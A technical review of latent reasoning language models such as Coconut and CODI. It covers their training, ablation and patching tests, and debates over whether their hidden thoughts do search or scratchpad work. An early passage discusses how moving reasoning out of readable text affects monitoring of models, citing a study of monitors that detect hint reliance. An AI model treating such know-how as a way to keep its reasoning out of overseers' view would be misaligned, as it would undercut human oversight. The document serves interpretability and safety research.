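# Do language models use their latent thoughts by degrees? Causal tests and standards of evidence

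## What are latent thoughts, and how are models trained to produce them?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Models do much better on many multi-step problems when they write out the intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. A latent reasoning model instead carries out its intermediate steps as vectors of numbers, called latent thoughts. It feeds each vector back into itself in place of a token and produces words only for the answer.

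Much of the research concerns two such models, Coconut and CODI. Researchers disagree on whether these models use their latent thoughts at all. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports high accuracy on some tasks with the thoughts switched off. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can use their latent thoughts to a greater or lesser degree.

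The dispute matters for oversight because a latent reasoning model leaves no written reasoning to check. When a model does reason in writing, a person or a second program can read the text for signs of trouble. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026), this often works reasonably well, even though the written steps do not always reflect what drove the answer.

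It is less clear how much oversight is lost when reasoning is no longer written as text. Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned models to rely on hints in the problems, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and tested whether a monitor could tell when a hint had changed the answer. A small classifier that took the network's internal activations at the answer as input did well most consistently. Success depended more on the task and on access to the internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. This is fairly encouraging, though it concerns one behavior in models of about a billion parameters. It also means that overseers have to interpret vectors instead of reading text, which requires knowing what the vectors do.

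Aswal and colleagues discuss deployment as a future step and say the safety concern will grow as latent reasoning models get larger and enter agentic systems. They name no deployed frontier model that reasons this way, which leaves open whether one exists. Their own models have at most 1.24 billion parameters.

### The latent loop

In ordinary generation, the network (a transformer) turns the text so far into a hidden state at each position. Call the last of these $h_t$. The model multiplies it by an output matrix $W$, converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, $\text{softmax}(Wh_t)$, and picks one token. That token re-enters the network as its embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. So the next input carries the identity of one token and nothing else that $h_t$ held. (Later positions can still draw on the network's earlier activations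 through attention, so the rest is not lost altogether.)

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the paper that introduced Coconut, cut out the detour through the vocabulary. The last hidden state itself becomes the next input. In slightly simplified notation, Aswal and colleagues give the loop as

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_1, \dots, e_t\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

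Here $x$ is the question, $E$ looks up the embeddings of its tokens, $F_\theta$ is the transformer, and the subscript selects the hidden state at the last position. The function $g$ prepares that state to be fed back in as input. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the state unchanged; in CODI, it is a small two-layer network trained along with the rest of the model. The loop begins with $h_0$, which depends only on the question. After $K$ rounds, the model goes back to producing tokens, with the question and all $K$ vectors in its input. Aswal and colleagues set $K$ to six.

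Special markers open and close the latent stretch. Hao and colleagues tried training a classifier to decide when the stretch should end, but kept a constant length because it was simpler and worked about as well.

Latent thoughts are attractive partly because they can take fewer tokens than written reasoning, and because a vector can hold more than a word. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports an average of 31 tokens per arithmetic problem for a model that reasons in writing and about 9 for Coconut. Hao and colleagues argue that most words in a written chain serve fluency, and that a hidden state need not specify a single next step, whereas a written sentence must.

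### Six thoughts on one problem

A latent thought is the same kind of vector that normally yields a token, so a researcher can multiply it by the output layer's matrix $W$ to see which tokens would score highest if the model were writing. This method, called the logit lens, misses anything that takes more than one token to express, and the model itself never converts its vectors to tokens during its latent steps.

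Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied it to a Coconut model solving a word problem about how long Carmen spent on puzzles over a weekend. She solved 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70.

| Hidden state | Highest-ranked tokens under the logit lens | Counterpart in the written solution |
|---|---|---|
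| $h_0$ | the marker that precedes an answer, then 3 and 10 | operands of the first product |
| $h_1$ | 30 | first product |
| $h_2$ | an end-of-text marker | none |
| $h_3$ | the answer marker, then 5 and 8 | operands of the second product |
| $h_4$ | 40 | second product |
| $h_5$ | the answer marker, then 30 | first product again |
| $h_6$ | 70 | the sum |

The six states from $h_0$ to $h_5$ are the latent thoughts, because the model feeds them back as inputs. The network computes the state in the last row, $h_6$, when it receives the sixth thought. This state is not fed back, because the next input is the closing marker, after which the model writes 70.

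This looks a lot like a worked solution with the words taken out, though Dilgren and Wiegreffe chose the example to show a case where their search had found every step of the written solution. The lens shows only what an observer can decode from a vector, not whether the rest of the network uses the 30 in $h_1$.

### The two tasks and the two base models

Carmen's problem comes from GSM8K-Aug, the dataset used for the arithmetic task. It contains school word problems, about 385,000 for training and 1,319 for testing, each with its solution written as a string of bare equations.

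The graph task is ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built to require planning. Each question lists many statements about invented categories, such as "every bompus is a wumpus", and asks which category an individual belongs to. In one example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus, and every wumpus is a zhorpus, so Tom is a zhorpus. The hard part is finding that path among statements that lead elsewhere. Correct paths take three to six steps. The dataset has 17,886 training questions and 500 test questions.

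The graph task is a choice between two options, so guessing gets about half the questions right, as Cui and colleagues note, while guessing on arithmetic problems gets close to none right. This difference affects how to interpret almost any result on these tasks.

Aswal and colleagues started from two existing language models. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and hidden states of 768 numbers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, from Meta, has 1.24 billion parameters and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. They trained a separate copy for each task and acknowledge that this may account for some of the differences between the tasks.

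### How Coconut and CODI learn

A latent thought has no correct value that a training set could supply, so the training has to shape it indirectly. Coconut does this with a staged curriculum. The model first learns to reason in writing. Then, stage by stage, latent thoughts take the place of the written steps, starting from the first. On the arithmetic task with GPT-2, each written step gives way to two thoughts, and Carmen's problem would go through these stages:

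- Stage 0: question, 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer
- Stage 1: question, two thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer
- Stage 2: question, four thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70, answer
- Stage 3: question, six thoughts, answer

On the graph task one thought replaces each step, over six stages, which again makes six thoughts.

At every stage, the loss (the error that training reduces) counts only the words after the thoughts. The thoughts are differentiable vectors, so the correction passes back through them. Hao and colleagues point out that this favors thoughts that make the following text easier to predict, rather than thoughts that compress the written steps they replaced. In stage 1 that text includes 5 × 8 = 40, but by stage 3 only the answer is left, and the loss does not require the model to use the thoughts to reach it.

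Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that the stages themselves were a weakness, since a model can forget in one stage what it learned in an earlier one. CODI has a single stage, in which one network plays two roles. As teacher, it trains on the question with the written reasoning and the answer. As student, it gets only the question, produces six latent thoughts, and then answers. The total loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first two measure how well each role predicts its text. The third, the distillation term, ties the roles together at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer:

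$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,\text{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\big|.$$

The sum runs over the network's $M$ layers. The stop-gradient, sg, keeps this term from altering the teacher's side, so the term only moves the student toward the teacher. The teacher has processed the whole written solution by the time it reaches the colon, and Shen and colleagues argue that this shifts its activations there by a roughly additive amount. The student has to produce the same shift from its thoughts.

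They also deleted the last written step from the training data. If 30 + 40 = 70 were left in, the teacher could copy the 70, and its activations at the colon would contain little reasoning worth passing on.

Shen and colleagues report that, on GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of the arithmetic test problems, compared with 44.1% for a model that reasons in writing, 34.1% for Coconut, and 19.1% for a model that answers at once. The training therefore improves accuracy, but we can't conclude from these results that the latent thoughts are the reason, because the models differ in what they saw during training as well as in how they run.

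### Two controls

Aswal and colleagues trained matched controls to tell those possibilities apart. A matched control is a model that lacks a proposed mechanism but is otherwise as similar as possible to the model under study.

The pause model tests the role of the feedback loop. It keeps Coconut's format, staged curriculum and thought positions, but the inputs at those positions are vectors learned in training, the same for every problem, instead of the previous hidden state. The hidden states at those positions still vary with the problem, because attention gives them access to the question. The network can process all the positions at once, since none depends on the output of the one before. The pause model therefore has extra room to compute but no chain of thoughts in which each is an input to the next. If a pattern appears in both Coconut and the pause model, the feedback loop is not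 necessary to produce it.

Mixed-curriculum Coconut tests the curriculum by keeping the loop and the number of thoughts but shuffling part of the training order. At each update, the model trains on the current stage with probability 0.7 and on some other stage with probability 0.3. The earlier stages all have fewer thoughts and more written steps than the final one, so, unlike ordinary Coconut, this model keeps practicing written reasoning until training ends.

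With GPT-2, the pause model scored 95.4% on the graph task against Coconut's 98.0%, and 26.4% on arithmetic against 35.7%. The loop therefore seems to add about nine points on arithmetic and very little on the graph task. The models are closely but not exactly matched. For the graph task on GPT-2, Aswal and colleagues trained the pause model on batches of 128 examples and Coconut on batches of 256. For the same task on Llama, mixed-curriculum Coconut's batches were twice the size of Coconut's. CODI differs more, because its training adjusts a small set of added weights while the other models update all of theirs. Comparisons between CODI and the Coconut family therefore mix several differences at once.

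### Ablation and patching

The logit lens does not change the computation. To find out whether a thought affects the answer, a researcher has to change something, and most experiments do so in one of two ways.

Ablation removes part or all of the latent thoughts. The simplest version removes all of them, reducing $K$ from six to zero, so the model answers immediately after the question. Finer versions zero a single thought, or one component of a thought, and leave the rest in place. If accuracy falls, the model needed what the researcher removed. The model can do without it if accuracy holds, but may still have used it when it was present.

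Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Aswal and colleagues run the model on one problem, say Carmen's, and then on a partner problem with a different answer. In the second run, they replace the hidden state at a chosen layer and position with the one from Carmen's run. If the output shifts toward 70, the answer to Carmen's problem, the copied state carries information that can determine the answer.

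Either method can leave the network in an off-distribution hidden state, meaning one unlike any it produces when it runs normally. If the answer then changes, the change may reflect the disturbance more than the thought's ordinary role.

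## What could it mean to use a thought to a degree?

Removing a thought and replacing it can point to opposite conclusions about the same model, because they measure different things. The claim by Aswal and colleagues that models use their latent thoughts to a greater or lesser degree therefore depends on what counts as use. There are at least three candidates:

- Necessity is how much performance a model loses when a researcher takes the thoughts away.
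- Steerability is how far changing a thought can change the answer, whether or not the model normally needs the thought.
- Content dependence is how much the answer depends on what this problem's thoughts encode, as opposed to some thought being present.

These can come apart almost completely. Imagine three models that solve every problem when they run normally.

The placeholder model works out the answer from the question, but the circuit that does this runs only when the thought positions hold a nonzero vector, which can be any nonzero vector. The two-route model works out the answer both directly from the question and through its thoughts. It gives the answer its thoughts encode, if there is one, and otherwise gives the direct answer. The overload model also works from the question, and thoughts of ordinary size have too little effect to change its answer. But a vector 50 times longer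 than usual, pointing in the right direction, overrides the rest of the network.

| Invented model | Accuracy lost without thoughts | Answers that change with another problem's thoughts | Answers that some nonzero vector can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-route | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Overload | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The columns measure necessity, content dependence and steerability, in that order. Content dependence implies steerability, since swapping in another problem's thoughts is one way to change the thoughts. Otherwise, a high score in one column doesn't imply a high or low score in another.

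Aswal and colleagues point out that a model can solve a task without its thoughts and still contain directions that steer its predictions. This is true of both the two-route model, whose thoughts supply the answer in every normal run, and the overload model, whose thoughts normally don't affect the answer. So finding such directions doesn't show what the thoughts do when nobody intervenes on them.

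Experiments on latent reasoning have begun to separate these quantities. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes whether a single step is necessary from whether the answer requires the full set of steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) includes experiments that drop thoughts and experiments that transplant them from other problems.

### Switches and dials

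Philosophers of biology have studied a similar distinction. Calcott discusses an example from the philosopher James Woodward in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, a radio with an on-off switch and a tuning dial. Both affect the sound, but the switch controls only whether a program plays, while the dial controls which one.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to put a number on this difference:

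$$\text{SPEC} = I(\hat{C}; E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C}).$$

Here $C$ is the cause and $E$ is the effect. The hat means that a researcher sets the cause instead of observing it. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The formula gives how much our uncertainty about the effect falls once we know how the researcher set the cause.

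Suppose a researcher can put eight different contents into a thought, all equally likely, and each leads to a different answer. The content then has a specificity of 3 bits. The thought can only be present or absent, so the specificity of its presence can't exceed 1 bit. In the placeholder model, the content has a specificity of zero.

Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. If one of the eight contents comes up 93% of the time and the others 1% each, specificity falls from 3 bits to about 0.56, even though the model is the same. A score for a latent thought therefore depends on whether the researcher draws the contents from ordinary runs or makes them up. Because the graph task has two answer options, no thought can have more than 1 bit of specificity for the final choice, as long as the model picks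 one of them.

This measure captures the range of a cause's influence. Calcott distinguishes range from how close the relation between cause and effect is to one-to-one, which one can measure by dividing $I(\hat{C}; E)$ by the joint entropy $H(\hat{C}, E)$. A switch that is on half the time gets the maximum score of 1, despite its small range. A thought with eight equally likely contents, four leading to each of two answers, has the same range as the switch but scores 1/3. Calcott argues against merging the two properties into one score and gives the example of DNA, whose sequences produce an enormous range of outcomes even though different sequences can have the same product. There is therefore more than one way to measure how dial-like a thought is.

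Biologists call a cause permissive if it merely lets a process go ahead, and instructive if it directs the outcome. Calcott's main example is the signal that starts the organization of an embryo. The signal turned out to be simple, though many biologists had expected it to carry elaborate instructions because the result is so complex. The complexity lay elsewhere. A latent thought could also be permissive. A model might fail at multi-step arithmetic without its thoughts even if they contain none of the arithmetic.

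### Degrees over a dataset and within a problem

Even when a percentage measures a single quantity, such as necessity, it can describe two different situations. Suppose two models each solve all 100 problems in a set, and each averages 70 when a researcher removes the thoughts. In the patchy model, 30 problems depend entirely on the thoughts and the other 70 don't depend on them at all. In the diluted model, the chance of a correct answer falls from 100% to 70% on every problem.

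Both models have lost 30 points, but only the diluted model depends on its thoughts by degrees within a single problem. The patchy model depends on them completely in 30% of problems and not at all in the rest.

Repeated runs would distinguish the patchy model from the diluted one, provided both sample their answers at random according to their own probabilities. The patchy model fails on the same 30 problems every time. The diluted model also fails on about 30 per run, but any two runs share only about 9 failures, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A single accuracy figure can't show this difference, and it can't show whether some answers improved. In a model that starts well below 100%, a loss of 30 points could mean that 40 answers went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right.

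If the models use greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable token, the diluted model no longer loses any points on one-token answers, because the right answer still has a probability of 70%, but the patchy model still loses 30 points.

### Thresholds

Greedy decoding turns a smooth change inside the network into an all-or-nothing change in the output. The answer to Carmen's puzzle problem is 70, and suppose the only rival answer is 40. The log-odds of the right answer are $L = \ln(p_{70}/p_{40})$, so positive values favor 70. Suppose the question alone gives log-odds of −1 and the thought adds 2 at full strength. If a researcher scales the thought's contribution by a factor $s$, then $L = -1 + 2s$.

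| Strength $s$ | Log-odds of 70 | Probability of 70 | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% | 40 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 38% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | tie |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 62% | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 70 |

The log-odds rise in a straight line, while the answer changes once, at the halfway point. On another problem, the question alone gives log-odds of 3. The same thought raises them to 5, which moves the probability of the right answer from 95% to 99%, so the greedy answer never changes. The thought adds 2 to the log-odds in both problems, but removing it flips the answer to only one of them. A flip rate therefore depends on how close the model already was to switching answers, as well as on the thought's influence.

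It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and see a graded response when each problem behaves like a switch. Suppose that on each of 100 problems the thought has no effect until its strength passes some threshold, and that the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At half strength, the thought takes effect on about 50 problems, and at three-quarters strength, on about 75. Plotted over the whole dataset, the response is a straight line.

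A curve over many problems can be smooth even if the thought has no graded influence within any one problem, and the answer to a single problem can flip suddenly even if nothing inside the network acts as a switch. It helps to record probabilities for each problem separately. Aswal and colleagues compare full probability distributions in their patching experiments, which can detect shifts that their flip rates miss because the answer doesn't change.

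### Redundancy

The two-route model has a necessity of zero because either route is enough on its own. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares this arrangement to an OR gate, a logic circuit that is on if either input is on, and contrasts it with an AND gate, which needs both.

OR and AND gates respond differently to the two directions of patching. Copying activations from a run on an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain the behavior. Copying normal activations into the altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. With an OR gate, disrupting one input leaves the behavior intact, and restoring one brings it back. With an AND gate, disrupting one input breaks the behavior, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that necessity and sufficiency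 don't imply each other.

A necessity score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the thoughts do 30% of the reasoning. If the thoughts and the question feed an OR gate, both routes have a necessity score of 0%, and if they feed an AND gate, both score 100%.

Partial backups also produce intermediate scores. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer during factual recall caused another to increase its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% for this compensation. A researcher who removed such a component would measure only the remaining 30% of its effect and might take it for a minor contributor, though it supplied the whole effect in the intact network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behavior on text from across the models' pretraining data and describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

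*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many of these parts are counterweights, which push against a component all the time, rather than backups that wait for it to fail. Removing the component releases the counterweight, which looks like compensation. In a Gemma model that judged statements true or false, one neuron normally worked against the correct verdict, contributing −2.1 on a log-probability scale. Its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal it opposed.

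None of these three studies involved latent thoughts. But latent reasoning models have the same kinds of parts, so there is no reason to assume that an ablation leaves the rest of the model working as before.

### Is graded use guaranteed, or true by definition?

A skeptic could object that graded influence is inevitable. A transformer's output probabilities are a continuous function of its hidden states. If a researcher changes a thought $h$ by a small amount $\delta$, the log-probability of an answer $a$ changes by roughly

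$$\nabla_h \log p(a \mid h) \cdot \delta.$$

A small change $\delta$ to a latent thought has some effect unless the gradient in that direction is exactly zero, and a smaller $\delta$ has a smaller effect. In written reasoning, most small changes don't reach the next input because the model picks a single token, but the latent loop passes them on.

I think this objection succeeds against the claim that a thought's influence is rarely exactly zero.

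The same is true of the overload model, and even of an untrained network. But continuity sets no minimum size for an effect and does little to constrain its shape. For example, the response $1/(1+e^{-100(s-0.5)})$, where $s$ is again the thought's strength, is continuous. Yet it stays below 1% up to a strength of 0.45 and is above 99% by 0.55, so in practice it is a switch. Experiments therefore have to determine whether a thought's influence builds up over its normal range or arrives all at once.

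The other objection is that the claim is circular. Aswal and colleagues write that use is graded, "scaling with a thought's causal effect on model behavior". If use means causal effect, this would be true whatever the experiments found. The claim is informative only if use and causal effect are measured in different ways. For example, researchers could test whether the models that lose the most accuracy without their thoughts are also the ones whose answers most often follow transplanted thoughts. The two-route and placeholder models show that these two measures could disagree.

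Ahmad and colleagues give a useful example of how to meet both objections, though for neurons in ordinary language models. They point out that deleting a component tests it at only one point, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. They paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the attribute asserted, and found one or two neurons per model that accounted for much of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then set those neurons to a range of values between their normal activation (a dose of +1) and their activation on the partner statement (a dose of −1), and measured how the contributions of other components changed.

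Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines' predictions were typically off by about 9% of a component's response range. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Beyond −1 the response leveled off, so the proportionality holds only within the natural range. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well. Their points are also averages over many prompts, so a line could appear even if each prompt had a threshold, as long as the thresholds fell at different doses.

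To address the circularity, they also used the weights, without running the model, to measure how well the output of the verdict-carrying neuron aligns with what each downstream component reads. This alignment had a rank correlation of between 0.55 and 0.82 with the size of the measured slopes in the four models. The correlation could have been zero, so the result is more than a restatement that components with larger effects have larger effects. However, the alignment tracked each component's effect in the unmodified model about as closely, so the result isn't specific to the slope.

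A comparable claim about latent thoughts might be that, on most individual arithmetic problems, moving a thought step by step toward a partner problem's thought shifts the log-odds of the answer roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and by more than an equally large move in a random direction. This claim specifies the kind of use (content dependence), the unit (a single problem), the range and the comparison. It would be false if the log-odds on most problems stayed flat and then jumped, or if equally large moves in random directions shifted them just as much.

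## Can readable patterns in the thoughts show that they do any work?

The two best-known accounts of what latent thoughts do came from decoding them. On the graph task, Coconut's thoughts seem to hold several paths at once, as if the model were searching the graph. On arithmetic, CODI's thoughts seem to store intermediate results, as on a scratchpad. Later studies found similar patterns in models that lack the proposed mechanisms, so it is unclear what a readable pattern is evidence for.

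### Coconut as a search

Breadth-first search considers every node in a graph that is one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on, instead of following one path to its end. Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut does something similar. To test this, they cut the latent stretch short and had the model write out the rest of its reasoning. The model gave each category a probability of coming next in the written chain, and they interpreted that probability as the model's estimate of how promising that node was.

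In one problem, four categories are one step away from an individual called Alex. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to lempus. After two, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which is reached through a different first step, grimpus, so the model hadn't committed to lempus after the first thought. Across the test set, the model spread its probability widely after the first thought and less widely after the second. Its estimates were also more accurate for nodes near the end of a path than for nodes farther from it, which would make it worthwhile to postpone a choice.

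Researchers call it superposition when one vector holds several candidates like this. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a theoretical construction in which a simplified transformer solves a graph problem this way. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyzes how training could produce the same behavior in a two-layer transformer. The key quantity, a score for the strength of the model's local search, stays bounded during training, which balances exploring several continuations against committing to one. These results show that superposition is possible, but Cui and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far the results apply to models trained on real data.

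The original results already gave a reason for doubt. Hao and colleagues trained a variant with pause tokens in place of the thoughts, and it solved 96.6% of the graph problems, while Coconut solved 97.0%.

### The same pattern without a feedback loop

Aswal and colleagues applied this way of reading the thoughts to the whole test set. After $k$ thoughts, they gave the model the word "Every" and computed the probability it assigned to each node $k$ steps from the start. If Coconut searches, the entropy over these candidates should start high and fall, and the top candidate should increasingly be one that leads to the target. In the GPT-2 results below, an entropy of 1 means the probability is spread evenly over the candidates, and 0 means one candidate has all of it.

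| Thoughts so far | Entropy, Coconut | Entropy, pause model | Entropy, mixed-curriculum Coconut | Top candidate correct, Coconut | Top candidate correct, pause model | Top candidate correct, mixed-curriculum Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
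| 4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 70.9% |

(Few of the graphs go deeper. Only 26 problems have at least two candidates at depth five.)

On GPT-2, the pause model reproduces Coconut's pattern almost exactly, although none of its thoughts feeds into the next. Mixed-curriculum Coconut has the feedback loop but starts out accurate and gets worse. The pattern on GPT-2 therefore seems to depend more on the training curriculum than on the loop. On Llama, the pause model again resembles Coconut, with the top candidate correct in 91.8% and 90.7% of problems after four thoughts, but mixed-curriculum Coconut no longer shows the reversed pattern.

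After one thought, Coconut and the pause model on GPT-2 give the candidate nodes a total probability of 0.00, to two decimals, whereas mixed-curriculum Coconut gives them 0.97. Coconut's entropy of 0.47 therefore measures how it divides a negligible amount of probability, so it is weak evidence that the first thought keeps several paths open.

A finding by Cui and colleagues may explain the gap. When they gave Coconut fewer thoughts than usual on arithmetic, it often went straight to the answer instead of writing the remaining steps, probably because later training stages had overwritten what it learned in earlier ones. Mixed-curriculum Coconut continues to be trained on writing those steps. So this measurement may partly reflect how reliably a model still writes out the remaining steps.

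At shallow depths, the ranking of candidates is also weak evidence of search. After one forced thought, GPT-2 with no training on the task ranked a correct node first in 68.8% of problems, slightly more often than Coconut did. Untrained Llama scored 69.2%, compared with 66.8% for Coconut.

### Pruning

Cui and colleagues looked for signs of search in GPT-2 Coconut on arithmetic, where it relies least on shortcuts. They first changed the curriculum so that later stages kept including examples from earlier ones, which stopped the model from skipping to the answer and raised its accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%. They then had the model do some steps latently and write out the rest 100 times, sampling each token according to its probability. In a second set of runs, for comparison, the model wrote out those first steps, always choosing the most probable token, before sampling the rest.

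Latent steps left more possibilities open than written steps. After one latent step, the 100 continuations reached 28.4 different final answers on average, compared with 9.3 after one written step. But the number of different next steps rose only from 18.8 after one latent step to 20.4 after two, then fell to 15.8 after five. A breadth-first search should keep accumulating candidates, so Cui and colleagues conclude that the model drops some of them before exploring them properly.

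This only partly conflicts with the account by Hao and colleagues, who also described the model as gradually eliminating wrong paths. How much pruning breadth-first search allows is partly a question of definition. A more serious problem is that a confused model would also produce varied continuations. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 continuations was right on 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% after one written step. Yet the most common answer was right about 44% of the time in both cases, so the extra candidates often included the right answer without the model favoring it. After five steps, the most common answer was right 39.4% of the time with latent steps and 43.6% with written ones.

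Cui and colleagues also propose a trade-off in which stricter supervision of the thoughts leaves fewer possibilities open. On GPT-2, CoLaR, a method that trains each thought to match an average over several written tokens, reached only 3.2 different answers per problem, compared with 15.8 for the modified Coconut. But on Llama, CoLaR reached 7.6 and the more loosely supervised CODI only 6.4, so the trade-off doesn't hold across both base models.

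### When the answer comes first

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, applied the logit lens to a GPT-2 Coconut model on the graph task. They sorted the categories in each problem into four groups (the correct next step, neighbors that lead elsewhere, the target, and everything else) and compared their scores. In a model that reasons in writing, the correct next step scored highest at first, and the target overtook it only at the end. In Coconut, the target scored highest from the first position. They suggest that the model works out the answer from the question in a single pass and then copies it through the thoughts. This would fit with its 96.6% accuracy when they removed the thoughts.

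What researchers find in the thoughts depends heavily on their method. Hao and colleagues looked at what Coconut would write next and found a set of possible next steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared only category names and found the final answer. Aswal and colleagues applied the lens without that restriction and found that, at every position, a GPT-2 Coconut model's top token was the marker that precedes an answer. These results can all be correct, since a vector can contain several kinds of information.

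The best evidence for superposition comes from small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified graph task with 40 symbols. In these models, the readable pattern appeared only where the thoughts mattered. At the intermediate thoughts of a two-layer model, the correct next step had the highest probability, but its neighbors also had a good deal. Without its thoughts, this model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Models with eight and twelve layers didn't show the pattern, and the twelve-layer model did just as well without thoughts.

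Even so, the training explicitly taught the model to predict the $i$-th node of the path from $i$ thoughts. A model that is unsure of the next node would also spread its probability over the neighbors. To show that the model is searching, one would have to establish that later thoughts build on the less probable nodes as well as the most probable one.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds a model a weighted average of token embeddings in place of a single token. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, processed these averages almost exactly as it did single tokens. But the weights had a mean entropy of only 0.18 nats, equivalent to about 1.2 equally weighted tokens, so there was very little superposition to preserve. The researchers then fed equal mixtures of random tokens to a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. The pretrained model still narrowed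 the mixtures down sharply in its last layers, while a copy with random weights didn't. The researchers attribute this narrowing to pretraining, which rewards committing to one next token.

### CODI as a scratchpad

The scratchpad account began with Shen and colleagues. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Shen's team found the results of intermediate steps among the top five lens tokens of CODI's thoughts, and the numbers used in those steps among the ten input tokens with the most attention. Peters and colleagues went further in *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) and argued that CODI alternates between storing numbers in one thought and calculating with them in the next.

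Aswal and colleagues tested this by counting hits among the seven hidden states from $h_0$ to $h_6$. A state is a hit if its decoded tokens include a true intermediate result. As controls, they forced thought positions on two models without latent training, the original language model and one trained to reason in writing. The table compares each model's average hit rate with its ordinary accuracy on arithmetic.

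| Model | Hit rate, GPT-2 | Accuracy, GPT-2 | Hit rate, Llama | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| Pause model | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| No task training | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |

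The hit rate is a bad guide to a model's accuracy. On GPT-2, the pause model has the most readable states and the lowest accuracy of the four models with trained thought positions. On Llama, mixed-curriculum Coconut has the least readable states and the highest accuracy of the four, though its accuracy barely depends on its thoughts. Llama without any task training scores as many hits as CODI but solves few of the problems.

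But averaging also removes the pattern that Peters and colleagues described. On GPT-2, CODI's hit rate is between 70% and 75% at $h_0$, $h_2$, $h_4$ and $h_6$, and about 0.5% at the states in between. The pause model's rate stays between 59% and 66% throughout. At CODI's four readable positions, CODI is ahead by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points. Intermediate results therefore appear as often in the pause model as in CODI, but they are spread across all the positions instead of every other one.

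The written-reasoning model is the more relevant control for the alternation. Its hit rates on GPT-2 are 52%, 7%, 41%, 10%, 39%, 12% and 36%, so a weaker alternation can arise without CODI's distillation. In Llama, CODI's strict alternation disappears. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that the alternation doesn't generalize, but they saw none in Coconut, whereas the averages from Aswal and colleagues show a clear one in GPT-2 Coconut.

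Aswal and colleagues also measured how often the $t$-th thought contains the result of the $t$-th step. The rate fell sharply with depth in every trained model, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. I don't find this very convincing. Many problems have only two or three steps, so later thoughts have no step to match. A model that writes its results in order, but only in every other thought, would also fail this test from the second result on. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) found such a layout in a Llama CODI model, which stored the first two results of three-step problems in its third and fifth thoughts.

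### Attention to the thoughts

Attention weights determine how much each earlier position contributes when the network computes a new one, so they might seem to show directly whether the answer draws on the thoughts. Cui and colleagues give two examples from Coconut. On a graph problem, the tokens that received the most attention while the model wrote its answer all came from the question, excluding the top token, which attracts attention regardless of content. On an arithmetic problem, most of the top tokens were latent thoughts.

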